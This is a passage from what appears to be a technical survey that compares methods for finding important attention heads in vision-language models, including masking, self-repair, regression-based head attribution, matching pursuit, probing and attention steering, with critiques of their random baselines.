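The same pattern would appear if masking a head only disturbed the model and moved its answers closer to even odds. This could raise many heads on both rankings, which is a problem for the whole scoring method. A simple check is to compare the two scores across all 1,024 heads. If heads that rank high on one also tend to rank high on the other, the method is partly measuring confidence.

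A head's score may also reflect a constant push towards "yes" or "no", even if the head is positive in one task and negative in another. The full set of questions is balanced between the two answers, but the questions a model gets wrong may not be. If most of its mistakes in a task are wrong "no" answers, any head that favours "no" will look negative in that task. Scoring yes and no questions separately would reveal this.

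A head that works against the right answer isn't necessarily faulty either. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) added up the contributions of individual neurons and attention channels in 18 text models. The combined push away from the predicted word was typically seven times the net push towards it. Oskin attributes most of this to maintaining the residual stream rather than to a competing answer. These components are much smaller than heads, but the result suggests that opposing contributions are normal in such models.

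### An unexplained pattern in the head numbers

Heads with index 11 fill 44 of the 140 places on LLaVA's lists, 14 positive and 30 negative. With 32 heads per layer, chance would give about four. Much of the excess comes from the three late heads that appear on every negative list. But even counting each head once, 12 of the 83 different heads have index 11, compared with the two or three expected by chance.

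This is strange because the numbering within a layer is arbitrary. Reordering the heads together with their matrices would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so there is no obvious reason for head 11 in one layer to resemble head 11 in another. Wang and colleagues do not explain the pattern. InstructBLIP has a similar pattern, with index 30 filling 24 of 139 places. Its lists also contain mistakes, with L23.H30 appearing twice on two of them and only nine entries on another.

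The cause could be a real peculiarity of the weights or a fault in the code that selects and averages the heads. A researcher could test this by shuffling the heads in every layer, along with their matrices, and scoring them again. A real effect should move with the weights to their new positions, whereas code with an indexing fault would probably still select position 11. V-SEAM's dependence on the coordinate system would not affect this test, because shuffling whole heads leaves the mean of the others unchanged. Until someone runs the test, the LLaVA lists warrant caution.

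### Attention to the object

As further support, Wang and colleagues measured the share of each head's attention that falls inside the box around the relevant object, then averaged it over the ten positive or negative heads.

| Task | Heads | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Positive | 83.8% | 79.2% |
| Animals | Negative | 7.1% | 8.5% |
| Actions | Positive | 87.0% | 85.4% |
| Actions | Negative | 15.6% | 13.9% |

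The negative heads often attended to background such as grass or walls. The gap between the two groups is large and comes from a different kind of measurement than the masking scores, so it is some evidence that they behave differently. A comparison with random heads would make the gap easier to interpret. If the box covered 30 percent of the image, a head that spread its attention evenly would put 30 percent of its image attention inside the box, and the negative heads' 7 percent would mean that they avoid the object.

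It's also unclear what the percentages measure. Sun and colleagues found that from layer 3 onwards, attention in LLaMA2-7B goes mostly to a couple of tokens, such as the first word and the first full stop, and carries little content. If LLaVA behaves similarly, its heads could hardly direct 84 percent of all their attention to an animal, so the figure is probably a share of the attention given to image tokens. A head could then score highly while giving the image very little attention. In about half of the animal questions, the animal isn't in the picture, so it has no box. Wang and colleagues also don't explain how they mapped attention back to the boxes for InstructBLIP, whose visual tokens have no fixed places in the image.

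### When other heads compensate

A low masking score doesn't show that a head is unimportant, because other parts of the model can compensate for its absence. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was removed from a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and would be an obvious explanation for such backups.

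Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, showed that single heads are subject to the same effect. They first measured a head's direct effect, the amount its own vector adds to the logit of the right word. They then replaced its output with one from unrelated text and measured how much the logit fell:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

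If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and masking it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The masking score is then less than half of the head's direct contribution. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, especially in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. In some cases it exceeded the original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Averaging over many questions, as V-SEAM does, reduces this variation, but the score still tends to understate direct contributions.

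Part of the repair needs no other head at all. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so normalisation divides it by a smaller number, S′ instead of S, and everything that remains gets larger. For a head with only the final normalisation after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If the logit is 12, S/S′ is 1.02 and ΔDE is −0.5, the logit falls by only 0.27. A 2 percent change in the divisor has hidden almost half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for perhaps 30 percent of self-repair. In one head of a small model, they looked at the words to which the head contributed most. The divisor shrank for all of these words under zero masking, 99 percent under mean masking and 91 percent under resampling. If V-SEAM's replacement is as short as the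 calculation above suggests, it should behave much like zero here.

Other heads do take part in self-repair. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined the task with Mary and John, in which three heads of GPT-2 small copy the right name to the output. Two later heads normally lower that name's logit. When the three copying heads were masked, these two lowered it less, which accounted for 39 percent of the self-repair. Some backup heads, which had contributed little before, also began to support the right name.

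The two suppressing heads are called negative in that literature, but V-SEAM would probably put them on neither of its lists. Both heads weaken the answer the model favours, which is the opposite of what head C does. Masking either one raises the probability of the right answer on questions the model gets right and lowers it on questions it gets wrong.

### Masking many heads at once

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, ran into the problem of redundancy in VLMs. They showed each model 200 photographs with one main object and asked it to name the object in a single word. When they masked heads one at a time in LLaVA-1.5-7B, no head accounted for more than 5 percent of the logit in 80 percent of cases. Their solution, head attribution, masks many heads together and estimates each one's share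 by regression:

1. To mask a head, they replace only the keys and values it reads from the image tokens, using averages over 100 other photographs. The head can still pass information between words, whereas V-SEAM masks everything it does.
2. For each photograph, they mask a random 75 percent of all heads and record the logit of the right answer. They repeat this 10,000 times with different random sets.
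3. They rescale the logit so that it is 0 with all heads masked and 1 with none masked.
4. They fit a linear model to 80 percent of the runs and test it on the rest:

   predicted logit = b + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is 1 if head i is intact and 0 if it is masked, and b is a constant. The coefficient θᵢ is head i's estimated contribution. The regression includes a penalty that keeps the coefficients small unless the data support larger ones.

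A simple example shows why masking so many heads helps. Suppose heads A and B both carry the word "dog", and either one is enough to raise the logit by 4. Masking one head at a time gives both a score of zero. If each head is masked in 75 percent of the runs, A raises the logit by 4 whenever B is masked, so its average effect is 0.75 × 4 = 3, which is its coefficient in an ordinary regression. With 12.5 percent of heads masked, the coefficient would be only 0.5. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that the method worked best when it masked more than half of the heads.

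In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the linear model explained 82 percent of the variation in the logit on the test runs. This good fit shows that the heads' contributions are roughly additive when most heads are masked, but the intact model might behave differently. Kim and colleagues therefore used the coefficients to choose heads, then checked whether keeping only those heads restored the logit to 80 percent of its normal value and whether masking only those heads lowered it below 20 percent. Head attribution reached both thresholds with fewer heads than choosing them by single-head masking, by attention to the image or at random.

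It took considerably more heads to destroy the answer than to produce it, as we would expect if heads are redundant. Oskin found a similar but smaller difference in a text model, where eight components were enough to produce a prediction but thirteen had to be removed to change it.

The coefficients showed no significant correlation with how much attention a head gives to the image. In the LLaVA models, many heads in early layers attend strongly to the image but contribute little to the answer, so a researcher can't find the important heads by ranking them on image attention. This doesn't contradict V-SEAM's box overlap, which concerns where in the image a head looks. The coefficients did depend on the picture's content. The models relied on similar heads for photographs of the same or similar objects, even when the objects differed in size and position. Rewording the question made little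 difference, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.91 between the coefficients for the original question and for each of nine alternatives.

Kim and colleagues list the five most important heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B for each of three pictures, showing a dog, a boat and a doughnut. The lists contain ten different heads. None of them is on V-SEAM's object lists for the same model, and only L16.H4 is on any V-SEAM list, as a positive head for colour. Three pictures are a small sample, and the two studies use different masking methods and tasks. Naming an object requires the model to retrieve a word that V-SEAM's yes/no questions already contain. Even so, the lack of overlap suggests that which heads seem to matter for objects depends heavily on how a researcher asks the question and masks the heads.

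Head attribution needs about ten times as many runs per question as masking each head once, and takes about 0.8 hours per photograph on one graphics card. At that rate, the 12,647 questions in V-SEAM would take more than a year on one card. Kim and colleagues also used only questions that the model answered correctly, so their coefficients show which heads help it name an object but not which heads lead it to a wrong answer.

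## Finding heads by the concepts in their output

Masking measures how much a head changes the probability of the right answer, so it needs questions with known answers. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) rank heads without using answers, by how well a list of words, such as colour names, describes each head's output. In *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) train small classifiers to predict from a head's output what kind of reasoning step the model is carrying out. Both rankings show what a head's output contains but not whether the model uses it, so both groups then alter the highest-ranked heads and measure the effect.

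### The unembedding matrix as a dictionary

The unembedding matrix turns the final residual stream into logits and has one row for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of its row with the normalised residual stream, so a head that adds a vector pointing along the row for "red" directly raises the logit of "red". The rows can therefore serve as a dictionary that gives each token a direction.

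The logit lens, which Wang and colleagues used to interpret their layer results, applies this dictionary before the model has finished. If D is the unembedding matrix and h is the residual stream at a middle layer, then

LogitLens(h) = D · Norm(h)

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out that this amounts to assuming the later layers add nothing. Researchers can also apply the lens to the vector a single head adds.

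### Matching pursuit, step by step

The logit lens reads one vector at a time. To describe a head over a whole dataset, Basile and colleagues use simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, an algorithm from signal processing:

1. The researcher runs the model on n inputs and records the vectors that one head adds to the residual stream. Averaging over the prompt tokens, or over the image tokens in a VLM, gives one vector per input. These vectors form the rows of a matrix H.
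2. The remaining signal E starts out equal to H.
3. For each word j, the algorithm takes the dot product of the word's direction with every row of E, drops the signs and adds up the results: score(j) = Σᵢ |D[j] · Eᵢ|. It picks the word with the highest score.
4. It refits all the words picked so far, by finding the coefficients W that bring W · D[picked words] as close as possible to H.
5. It subtracts this fit from H to get a new E, and returns to step 3.

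The experiments typically use 50 rounds, which select exactly 50 words, according to Maiorca's doctoral thesis, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026). The thesis also corrects the original pseudocode, which left the newest word out of the refit.

Suppose the residual stream had only three numbers and the dictionary only two words, "red" (1, 0, 0) and "blue" (0.6, 0.8, 0). A head adds (4, 0, 1) for one image and (3, 4, 2) for another. In the first round, "red" scores 4 + 3 = 7 and "blue" scores 2.4 + 5 = 7.4, so the algorithm picks "blue". The best fit is 2.4 times "blue" for the first image and 5 times "blue" for the second, which leaves remainders of (2.56, −1.92, 1) and (0, 0, 2). In the second round, the algorithm picks "red" and refits both words, using only "red" (4 times) for the first image and only "blue" (5 times) for the second. Without the refit, the first image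 would have kept some "blue" because the two directions overlap.

To find the heads for a concept, Basile and colleagues keep only the rows of D that belong to the concept's words, then rank heads by the share of variance these words explain. If the researcher doesn't subtract the head's average output first, this share is

share = 1 − ‖E‖² / ‖H‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of all squared entries. In the example, H has a sum of 46 and the final E a sum of 5, so the two colours explain 89 percent of the head's output.

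With a single input and a single round, the procedure multiplies D by one vector and picks the largest result, as the logit lens does. The only real difference is that matching pursuit ignores signs, so it may pick a word that the head suppresses. Further rounds help by removing near-duplicates. The table compares the two methods on two heads of Mistral-7B, a text-only model, given trivia questions. For the logit lens, Basile and colleagues recorded the five highest-scoring words for each question, then took the five most frequent overall.

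| Head | Matching pursuit | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| L24.H20 | British, American, European, German, English | American (two versions of the token), Americans, America, California |
| L25.H14 | December, July, April, October, February | Sunday, breakfast, Oct, October, February |

Once the algorithm has subtracted "American", the direction for "Americans" has little left to explain, so a different nationality comes next.

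The share doesn't depend on the size of a head's output. If the head in the example added vectors a thousand times smaller, the colours would still explain 89 percent of them, although the head would hardly affect the answer. The share also doesn't depend on direction, so a head that consistently suppresses colour words can rank as high as one that promotes them. A longer word list generally explains more, so the scores can be used to compare heads for the same concept but not to compare different concepts. If the list has fewer than 50 tokens, the algorithm uses all of them, and the order in which it picks them doesn't matter.

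### Flipping heads in LLaVA-NeXT-7B

Basile and colleagues tested the ranking on LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a successor to LLaVA-1.5. The version they used has Mistral-7B as its language model instead of Vicuna-7B, so its head numbers don't correspond to those in V-SEAM's lists.

They flipped the sign of the chosen heads' outputs, which is rescaling with λ = −1. This is stronger than masking. If a head adds 0.4 to the gap between two logits, setting its output to zero directly lowers the gap by 0.4, while flipping its sign lowers the gap by 0.8. As a control, they flipped ten random sets of heads. Each set excluded the chosen heads and had the same number of heads in every layer as the chosen set.

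In the first experiment, the model classified images by choosing from a list of class names, which also served as the word list for selecting heads. The table shows accuracy after flipping 16 heads, as a fraction of normal accuracy. The last column shows the median of the ten random sets.

| Dataset | Images | Matching pursuit | Logit lens | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 0.28 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
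| SVHN | house numbers | 0.25 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| GTSRB | traffic signs | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| EuroSAT | satellite images | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| RESISC45 | aerial scenes | 0.82 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| DTD | textures | 0.94 | 1.04 | 0.99 |

The effect is very large for digits and traffic signs but small for aerial scenes and textures, which fell to 0.46 and 0.58 only when 32 heads were flipped. Ten random sets are few. Kadir and Sonntag (2026) found in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* that single random sets can differ widely, and they used up to 250. The small number hardly matters for MNIST, because the middle half of the random results lay between 0.99 and 1.00. The random sets match the chosen heads by layer but not by output size. If the chosen heads add longer vectors, flipping them disturbs the model more, whatever those vectors mean.

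The heads chosen for one dataset also affected related ones. MNIST and SVHN shared many heads, as did the two sets of images taken from above. Flipping the MNIST or SVHN heads badly damaged the recognition of traffic signs, which makes sense because many signs contain numbers. This pattern is better evidence of specialisation than the drop on a single dataset, since flipping heads that were important in general would damage recognition on all six.

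These results still don't show that the heads recognise digits, because Basile and colleagues chose heads whose outputs resemble the class names and counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the name. A model that recognised a 7 but could no longer produce the token "7" would fail in the same way. The traffic-sign result is some evidence for this explanation. Accuracy was below 1 percent, whereas blind guessing among the dataset's 43 classes would be right about 2.3 percent of the time, which suggests that the model gave systematically wrong answers or answers in the wrong form.

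Basile and colleagues tested specificity more directly on Mistral-7B. They selected heads with a list of country names and flipped them while the model answered trivia questions. Performance fell more on questions whose answer was a country than on the rest. Flipping heads selected with the logit lens lowered performance equally on both groups, so those heads mattered for answering trivia questions in general rather than for countries specifically.

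The word list doesn't have to be complete. In another test on Mistral-7B, flipping 32 heads selected using a list of toxic words cut the number of toxic responses to 49% of normal on one set of prompts and 66% on another. Toxic words that weren't on the list also became rarer. On the second set of prompts, flipping random heads raised toxicity to 113% of normal. Maiorca suggests that this happens because the random sets exclude the toxic heads and so disrupt heads that favour harmless text.

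### More colour words, but not necessarily the right ones

The second experiment with LLaVA-NeXT-7B used captions for everyday photographs. Basile and colleagues used lists of words for colours, sentiments and quantities to select heads. They flipped the heads or multiplied their outputs by 5, and counted how often words from the list appeared. They measured caption quality with CIDEr, which compares a caption's wording with captions written by people. All figures are fractions of the normal value.

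| Concept | Intervention | Concept words | CIDEr | Concept words, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | flip 16 heads | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.15 |
| Colours | multiply 32 heads by 5 | 2.44 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Sentiments | flip 16 heads | 0.10 | 0.98 | 1.32 |
| Sentiments | multiply 32 heads by 5 | 4.57 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| Quantities | flip 16 heads | 0.10 | 0.83 | 1.03 |
| Quantities | multiply 32 heads by 5 | 1.61 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

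Unlike the classification test, captioning lets the model use other words, and the captions mostly remained intact. The unedited model described one photograph as "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater." Flipping 16 colour heads removed only the word "pink". Multiplying the same heads by 5 changed the caption to "A black and brown dog wearing a pink sweater", which added two colours but omitted the dog's size and breed.

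The counts show that these heads control how often the model mentions colour, but they don't measure whether the added colours are correct. A caption with a green sweater would count as much as one with a pink sweater. CIDEr can't establish this either, because a single wrong colour changes only part of the wording it compares. In one example with the quantity heads, the unedited caption mentioned two women walking dogs, and the amplified one mentioned "Three people walking two dogs". The amplified caption has more number words, but counting them doesn't show whether a third person is in the photograph.

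Promoting colour words in general would do little to help a model answer V-SEAM's question "Is the shirt blue?" A head that promotes "blue" whenever anything in the picture is blue would help with some such questions and cause mistakes on others.

Rescaling more heads doesn't always have a larger effect. Multiplying 8 colour heads by 5 raised the number of colour words to 1.53 times the normal level, but doing the same to 16 heads raised it to only 1.39 times. The additional heads may have counteracted the others, which is possible because the ranking ignores signs.

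### Content that doesn't look like words

Matching pursuit can only find content that already points along word directions. Belrose and colleagues give several reasons not to assume that content in earlier layers does. The residual stream represents the same information differently at different depths, which they call representational drift. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens most often returned the current input token instead of a plausible next one. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it systematically favoured some words over others until the very end of the network.

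Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a matrix A and a vector b for each layer, which translate its vectors into the form the last layer uses:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A · h + b)

Basile et al. avoid this kind of training because applying it to single heads would require a separate translation for each head, which takes a lot of compute in large models. Their method needs no training, but it would give a low rank to a head in layer 5 that encodes colour in a form only later layers convert into words. Wang et al., Schaumlöffel et al. and Kim et al. all found influential heads around the middle of LLaVA-1.5, where this problem may be serious. The method may also miss heads that encode relations. The word "left" has a direction, but there may be no single word for whether the man or the horse is on the left.

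### Probing for eight functions

Jiang and colleagues don't require a head's output to resemble words. They let a classifier learn what to look for, following a similar study of text-only models by Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Mirrors*. Their dataset, CogVision, splits 1,409 visual reasoning questions into 5,744 subquestions, each labelled with one of eight functions:

- low-level visual reception, such as colour, shape and position
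- high-level visual reception, such as objects and scenes
- recall of visual knowledge
- recall of knowledge expressed in language
- extracting information from text
- mathematical reasoning
- inference
- decision-making

For example, one question shows a table from a medical study and asks for the odds ratio. The model must read four numbers from the image (high-level visual reception), recall the formula (language knowledge), calculate the result (mathematics) and choose the matching option (decision-making).

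For each subquestion that the model answers correctly, another language model picks the most informative tokens of the answer, and the researchers average each head's output over these tokens. They append the average output of all heads in the layer and train a probe for every head and function:

p(x) = sigmoid(θ · x)

Here x is the combined vector, θ is a set of learned weights and p is the estimated probability that the subquestion belongs to the function. Half of the training examples belong to the function and half come from the other seven functions, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The 10 percent of heads with the most accurate probes become the function's heads.

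This cutoff is generous. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about 2 percent of heads reached 90 percent accuracy for high-level visual reception and for mathematics, and fewer than 1 percent did for each of the other functions, so most of the chosen heads scored below 90 percent. Appending the layer average also means that all heads in a layer share half of their input. If the average alone identifies the function, every head in the layer will score well, making the heads harder to distinguish.

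The probe may also be detecting the type of token the model is producing rather than the function, because mathematical subquestions tend to have numbers as answers and recall questions tend to have nouns. Jiang and colleagues found no systematic differences in the wording or length of the subquestions, but the probes read the heads at the answer's tokens.

### Masking the probed heads

To test whether the model uses these heads, Jiang and colleagues masked them by multiplying their outputs by 0.001, then compared the effect with masking the same number of random heads. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a language model acting as judge accepted 65.9 percent of the mathematical answers with random heads masked and none with the mathematical heads masked. For low-level visual reception in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it accepted 83.2 percent with random heads masked and 30.0 percent with the visual reception heads masked.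 Masking the heads for one function also generally hurt that function more than masking the heads for another.

The results on other datasets were much less consistent. Jiang and colleagues masked the heads for high-level visual reception on OK-VQA, which combines images with general knowledge, and the mathematics heads on Clevr-Math. Each test used 200 questions.

| Model | OK-VQA, before → after | Clevr-Math, before → after |
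|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54 → 7% | 94 → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55 → 55% | 70 → 59% |
| InternVL3-2B | 46 → 44% | 20 → 29% |
| InternVL3-8B | 51 → 53% | 93 → 13% |
| Gemma-3n-E2B | 21 → 18% | 14 → 14% |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 20 → 21% | 14 → 13% |

The paper describes this as a significant drop across all models, but on OK-VQA only one of the six lost more than three points. On Clevr-Math, two models collapsed, one lost 11 points and one improved. The Gemma models were already so inaccurate on this task that their scores could not fall much further. The heads clearly matter to some models, but a high probe score doesn't reliably predict that masking will hurt a related task.

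### Shifting heads along a direction

Jiang and colleagues also tried to improve answers. For each chosen head, they subtracted its average output on wrongly answered subquestions from its average on correctly answered ones, then added a small multiple of this difference whenever the model ran:

x ← x + α · σ · (mean when correct − mean when incorrect)

Here σ is the spread of the head's outputs along this direction, and α was 0.1. Rescaling strengthens or weakens the head's output for the current image, whereas this shift adds the same vector for every image.

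The largest InternVL3 model tested, with 8 billion parameters, improved from 88.54 to 91.67 percent on recall of visual knowledge. The test set has only 96 such questions, so this is a rise from 85 to 88 correct answers. Even if the shift corrected three answers and spoiled none, three changes that were each equally likely to help or hurt would all help one time in eight.

The overall results are more encouraging than this one. Across the eight functions in the four Qwen and InternVL models, 21 of 32 scores rose after the shift, seven stayed the same and four fell. Most of the gains were small, however, and there was no comparison with the same shift in random heads, so it isn't clear that the probes chose the right ones.

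Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention in Space*, extended the approach to spatial questions and scored heads differently. They train one classifier on all heads together and allow a subquestion to have several functions. They multiply each head's activation by the gradient of the classifier's score to estimate how much the head contributed to the classification. Heads for spatial perception and relations were scarcer than those for other functions, and activating latent spatial heads raised InternVL3-2B's accuracy on both by more than 10 percent. The scarcity fits the models' poor performance on spatial questions, but because the gradient describes the classifier rather than the VLM, a function that is hard to classify could also appear to have few heads.

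### Labels, cost and blind spots

| | Masking in V-SEAM | Matching pursuit | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | the right answer to every question | a list of words | a function for every subquestion, and its answer |
| Model runs | one for every head and question | one per input | one per subquestion |
| May miss | heads whose work others can take over | content in a form unlike words | functions that nobody labelled |
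| May wrongly include | heads that affect only confidence or favour "yes" | heads whose output later layers ignore | heads that reflect the type of answer |

Matching pursuit needs by far the least computation, since it records all heads in one ordinary run per image. Probing also needs few runs, but its labels take a lot of work. GPT-4.1 wrote the subquestions, three people checked them, and a second model disputed about 39 percent of the answers, so a person had to settle those. The head rankings were almost identical when Jiang and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds, but changed noticeably when they left the main question or the earlier steps out of the prompt.

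Both alternatives handle redundant heads better than masking does, because they can rank two heads that do the same job equally highly. But neither measures how a head affects the right answer, so they don't separate heads that help from heads that cause mistakes. V-SEAM needs this distinction to decide which heads to strengthen and which to weaken.

A researcher could combine the methods by using a word list to select 32 heads and then masking only those. For V-SEAM's 12,647 questions, this would reduce the masked runs from 13 million to about 400,000. But the word list could easily miss general negative heads, such as the three late heads on all of V-SEAM's negative lists for LLaVA, because there is no reason to expect their outputs to resemble the words of any one concept.

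## Finding heads by where they look

Attention-pattern scores rank heads by how much they attend to the part of an image that a question is about. A researcher needs only the attention weights and the location of that region, such as a box around the dog, and can score every head in one ordinary run per question. The method doesn't work for questions about absent objects, because there is no region to locate. A high score also indicates only where a head attends. Kim and colleagues found that the heads that attend most to the image are often not the ones that contribute most to the answer, so heads chosen this way still need a causal test. Researchers have tested such heads by steering their attention and by masking the image from them, with different results.

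### The gaze score

Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, looked for heads that attend to whatever the model is currently describing. They used comic strips with six panels in a row, so that the right place to look was always clear. Their main model was Qwen3-VL-8B, whose language model has 36 layers of 32 heads, or 1,152 in total. They scored each head as follows:

1. They asked the model six questions about each strip: what is happening in the first panel from the left, in the second, and so on.
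2. For each question, they took the head's attention from the last token of the prompt to the image tokens and added it up within each panel. This gives a table with six rows and six columns, in which Aₖⱼ is the attention to panel j when the question is about panel k.
3. They averaged the tables over 500 strips.
4. The gaze score is the average of the diagonal, where the panel attended to is the one asked about:

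   gaze score = (A₁₁ + A₂₂ + … + A₆₆) / 6

A head that always gives 40 percent of its attention to the right panel scores 0.40. A head that gives the right panel 1 percent and the other panels nothing scores only 0.01. Gandikota and Bau wanted such heads to rank low, so they didn't divide by the head's total attention to the image. The drawback is that a head can score moderately well without responding to the question. If it always spreads 90 percent of its attention evenly over the six panels, it scores 0.15 and outranks a head that always gives 10 percent to the right panel and nothing to the others. However, a head that ignores the question can't score above 1/6, or about 0.17, because its score is one sixth of its total attention to the image. Most heads scored below 0.05, and a few above 0.5.

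The 100 highest-scoring heads, which Gandikota and Bau call gaze heads, are mostly in layers 20 to 28. A separate experiment found that the instruction to read the comic in reverse shifts the model's internal states in a consistent direction. Adding this direction to the residual stream made the model count panels from the right, but only when it was added in layers 20 to 28. When the model described a whole strip, the gaze heads attended to the first panel during its description, then shifted to the second within a few tokens of the text moving on to it.

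### Forcing the heads to look at one panel

Gandikota and Bau steered the gaze heads to test whether they influence the answer. They added a number δ to a head's pre-softmax attention scores for the tokens of a chosen panel and subtracted δ from its scores for the tokens of the other panels. Suppose a head can attend to three tokens: a word, a token in the chosen panel and a token in another panel.

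| | Word | Chosen panel | Other panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores before steering | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Weights before steering | 67% | 9% | 24% |
| Weights with δ = 3 | 27% | 73% | 0.5% |
| Weights with δ = 10,000 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Gandikota and Bau used a strength of 10,000. At that strength the head attends only to the chosen panel and no longer to the text, even though nothing was subtracted from the word's score. Rescaling, by contrast, changes only the size of the output and leaves the weights unchanged.

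They tested this on 500 new strips, steering towards each of the six panels in turn, which gave 3,000 cases. Each time, they asked the model about the main event of the whole strip, and another model, Claude Sonnet, picked the panel that the answer described best. Random guessing would match the target panel 16.7 percent of the time. They also steered heads chosen by two earlier methods, which select heads with unusually high attention to the image or with attention concentrated in one spot.

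| Heads steered | Answers describing the chosen panel |
|---|---|
| 100 gaze heads | 83.1% |
| 100 heads with unusually high image attention | 69.0% |
| 100 heads with concentrated image attention | 60.2% |
| 100 random other heads from layers 20 to 35 | 14.6% |
| All 1,152 heads | 0.9% |

Steering every head produced nonsense, presumably because no head could then attend to the question or the words written so far. Accuracy was 36 percent with 5 gaze heads, peaked at 83.1 percent with 100, and fell to 73 percent with 200. With other wordings of the question, accuracy ranged from 64.7 to 80.3 percent.

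The effect also held for ordinary photographs. When Gandikota and Bau steered the same heads towards an object in a photograph, the model named that object in 76.5 percent of cases, compared with 25.9 percent for other heads. When they switched the target comic panel every 50 tokens, the order of the descriptions closely followed the schedule, with a rank correlation of 0.87, which steering would be unlikely to produce if it merely confused the model.

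The random baseline is less reliable. The gaze heads cluster in layers 20 to 28, but the random heads came from layers 20 to 35, so they were later in the model on average. When Gandikota and Bau instead drew random heads from all those with below-median gaze scores, the baseline rose from 14.6 to 38.6 percent. Their scoring rule also lowers the baseline, because an answer nearly identical to the unsteered one counts as a miss even if it fits the chosen panel. Heads with no effect would therefore score close to zero, not 16.7 percent. The gap between 83 and 39 percent is still large, but the size of the advantage depends on the choice of random heads.

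### Twelve versions of the score

Kadir and Sonntag examined how much such results depend on the way the score is built. For a region R of the image, they write a head's score as

score = average over the source tokens i of (Σⱼ aᵢⱼ, summed over the image tokens j in R)

Here aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token i to token j, and the source tokens are the positions whose attention the researcher reads. Kadir and Sonntag varied three choices, again in Qwen3-VL-8B:

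- **The question** identifies the panel by position, as in the gaze score, or by description, as in "Find the truck."
- **The source** is the last token of the prompt, the tokens of the question, or the tokens of the model's answer.
- **The pictures** are strips of six comic panels or strips of six photographs.

These choices give 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 versions, and the gaze score is the one that uses positions, the last token and comics. Kadir and Sonntag listed the top 100 heads from each version and counted how many heads two lists shared when their versions differed in only one choice.

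| What differs | Heads shared, out of 100 (median) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| The pictures | 84 | 78–91 |
| The question | 55 | 35–79 |
| The source | 49 | 36–79 |

Reading the attention from a different position replaces about half the list of heads. Chance explains little of this change, since two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 heads. A claim to have found a model's visual heads therefore means little without the position used.

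The type of picture matters least, but both types came in the same six-panel layout. Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of images in *Mechanistic Insights into Functional Sparsity in Multimodal LLMs via CoRe Heads*. They scored the heads of the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B by attention from the question's tokens to the relevant region, using photographs, videos and two collections of documents. The rankings from any two datasets correlated at 0.79 to 0.92, and about 30 heads were in the top 5 percent for all four. The list therefore seems fairly stable across very different images when the source tokens are held fixed.

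### Random heads steer as well at full strength

Kadir and Sonntag tested all 12 lists with 400 grids of four photographs. The model had to choose among four lettered answers, each matching one photograph, and they read the probability of each letter directly, so they needed no judge. They steered the 100 heads once towards the photograph c that matched the correct answer and once towards a wrong one, d:

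steering score = P(c | steered towards c) − P(c | steered towards d)

If the correct answer has a probability of 0.70 in the first case and 0.45 in the second, the score is 0.25. A side effect that is the same in both cases cancels out.

For each list, they drew 20 layer-matched random sets, like those of Basile and colleagues. The 12 lists scored between −0.30 and 0.17, while individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84. No list steered significantly better than its random sets. Even for the list that came closest, 2 of the 20 random sets did as well or better. The gaze score's own list, from comics, scored −0.003.

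With a range this wide, a single random set is almost useless as a baseline, because a list that scores 0.15 would be far above a random set at −0.34 but far below one at +0.84. The amount of attention that heads gave to the image didn't explain the range, since the chosen heads gave it three to six times as much as the random ones but steered no better. In 11 further tasks, a random set had a steering score of 0.102, which was 73 percent of the 0.139 reached by a list built with a method like the gaze score.

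These results don't directly contradict the 83.1 percent. Gandikota and Bau steered the heads while the model wrote a description, whereas Kadir and Sonntag studied which single letter the model chose when asked about a grid. Heads may control descriptions but have little influence on single-letter answers. Repeating the comic-strip test with many layer-matched random sets of heads would show whether the advantage in that test is as large as it looks.

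The strength of the steering may also matter. Kadir and Sonntag also used 10,000, but they tried weaker values in a pilot with 200 grids. At a strength of 3, the two lists found with descriptions and the question's tokens scored 0.87 and 0.79, above all five of their random sets, which averaged −0.10 and 0.20. The gaze score's list from comics also beat its five random sets, at 0.31 against an average of −0.13, but the equivalent list from photographs did not. Five random sets are too few to be conclusive, since a list no better than random would beat all five one time in six.

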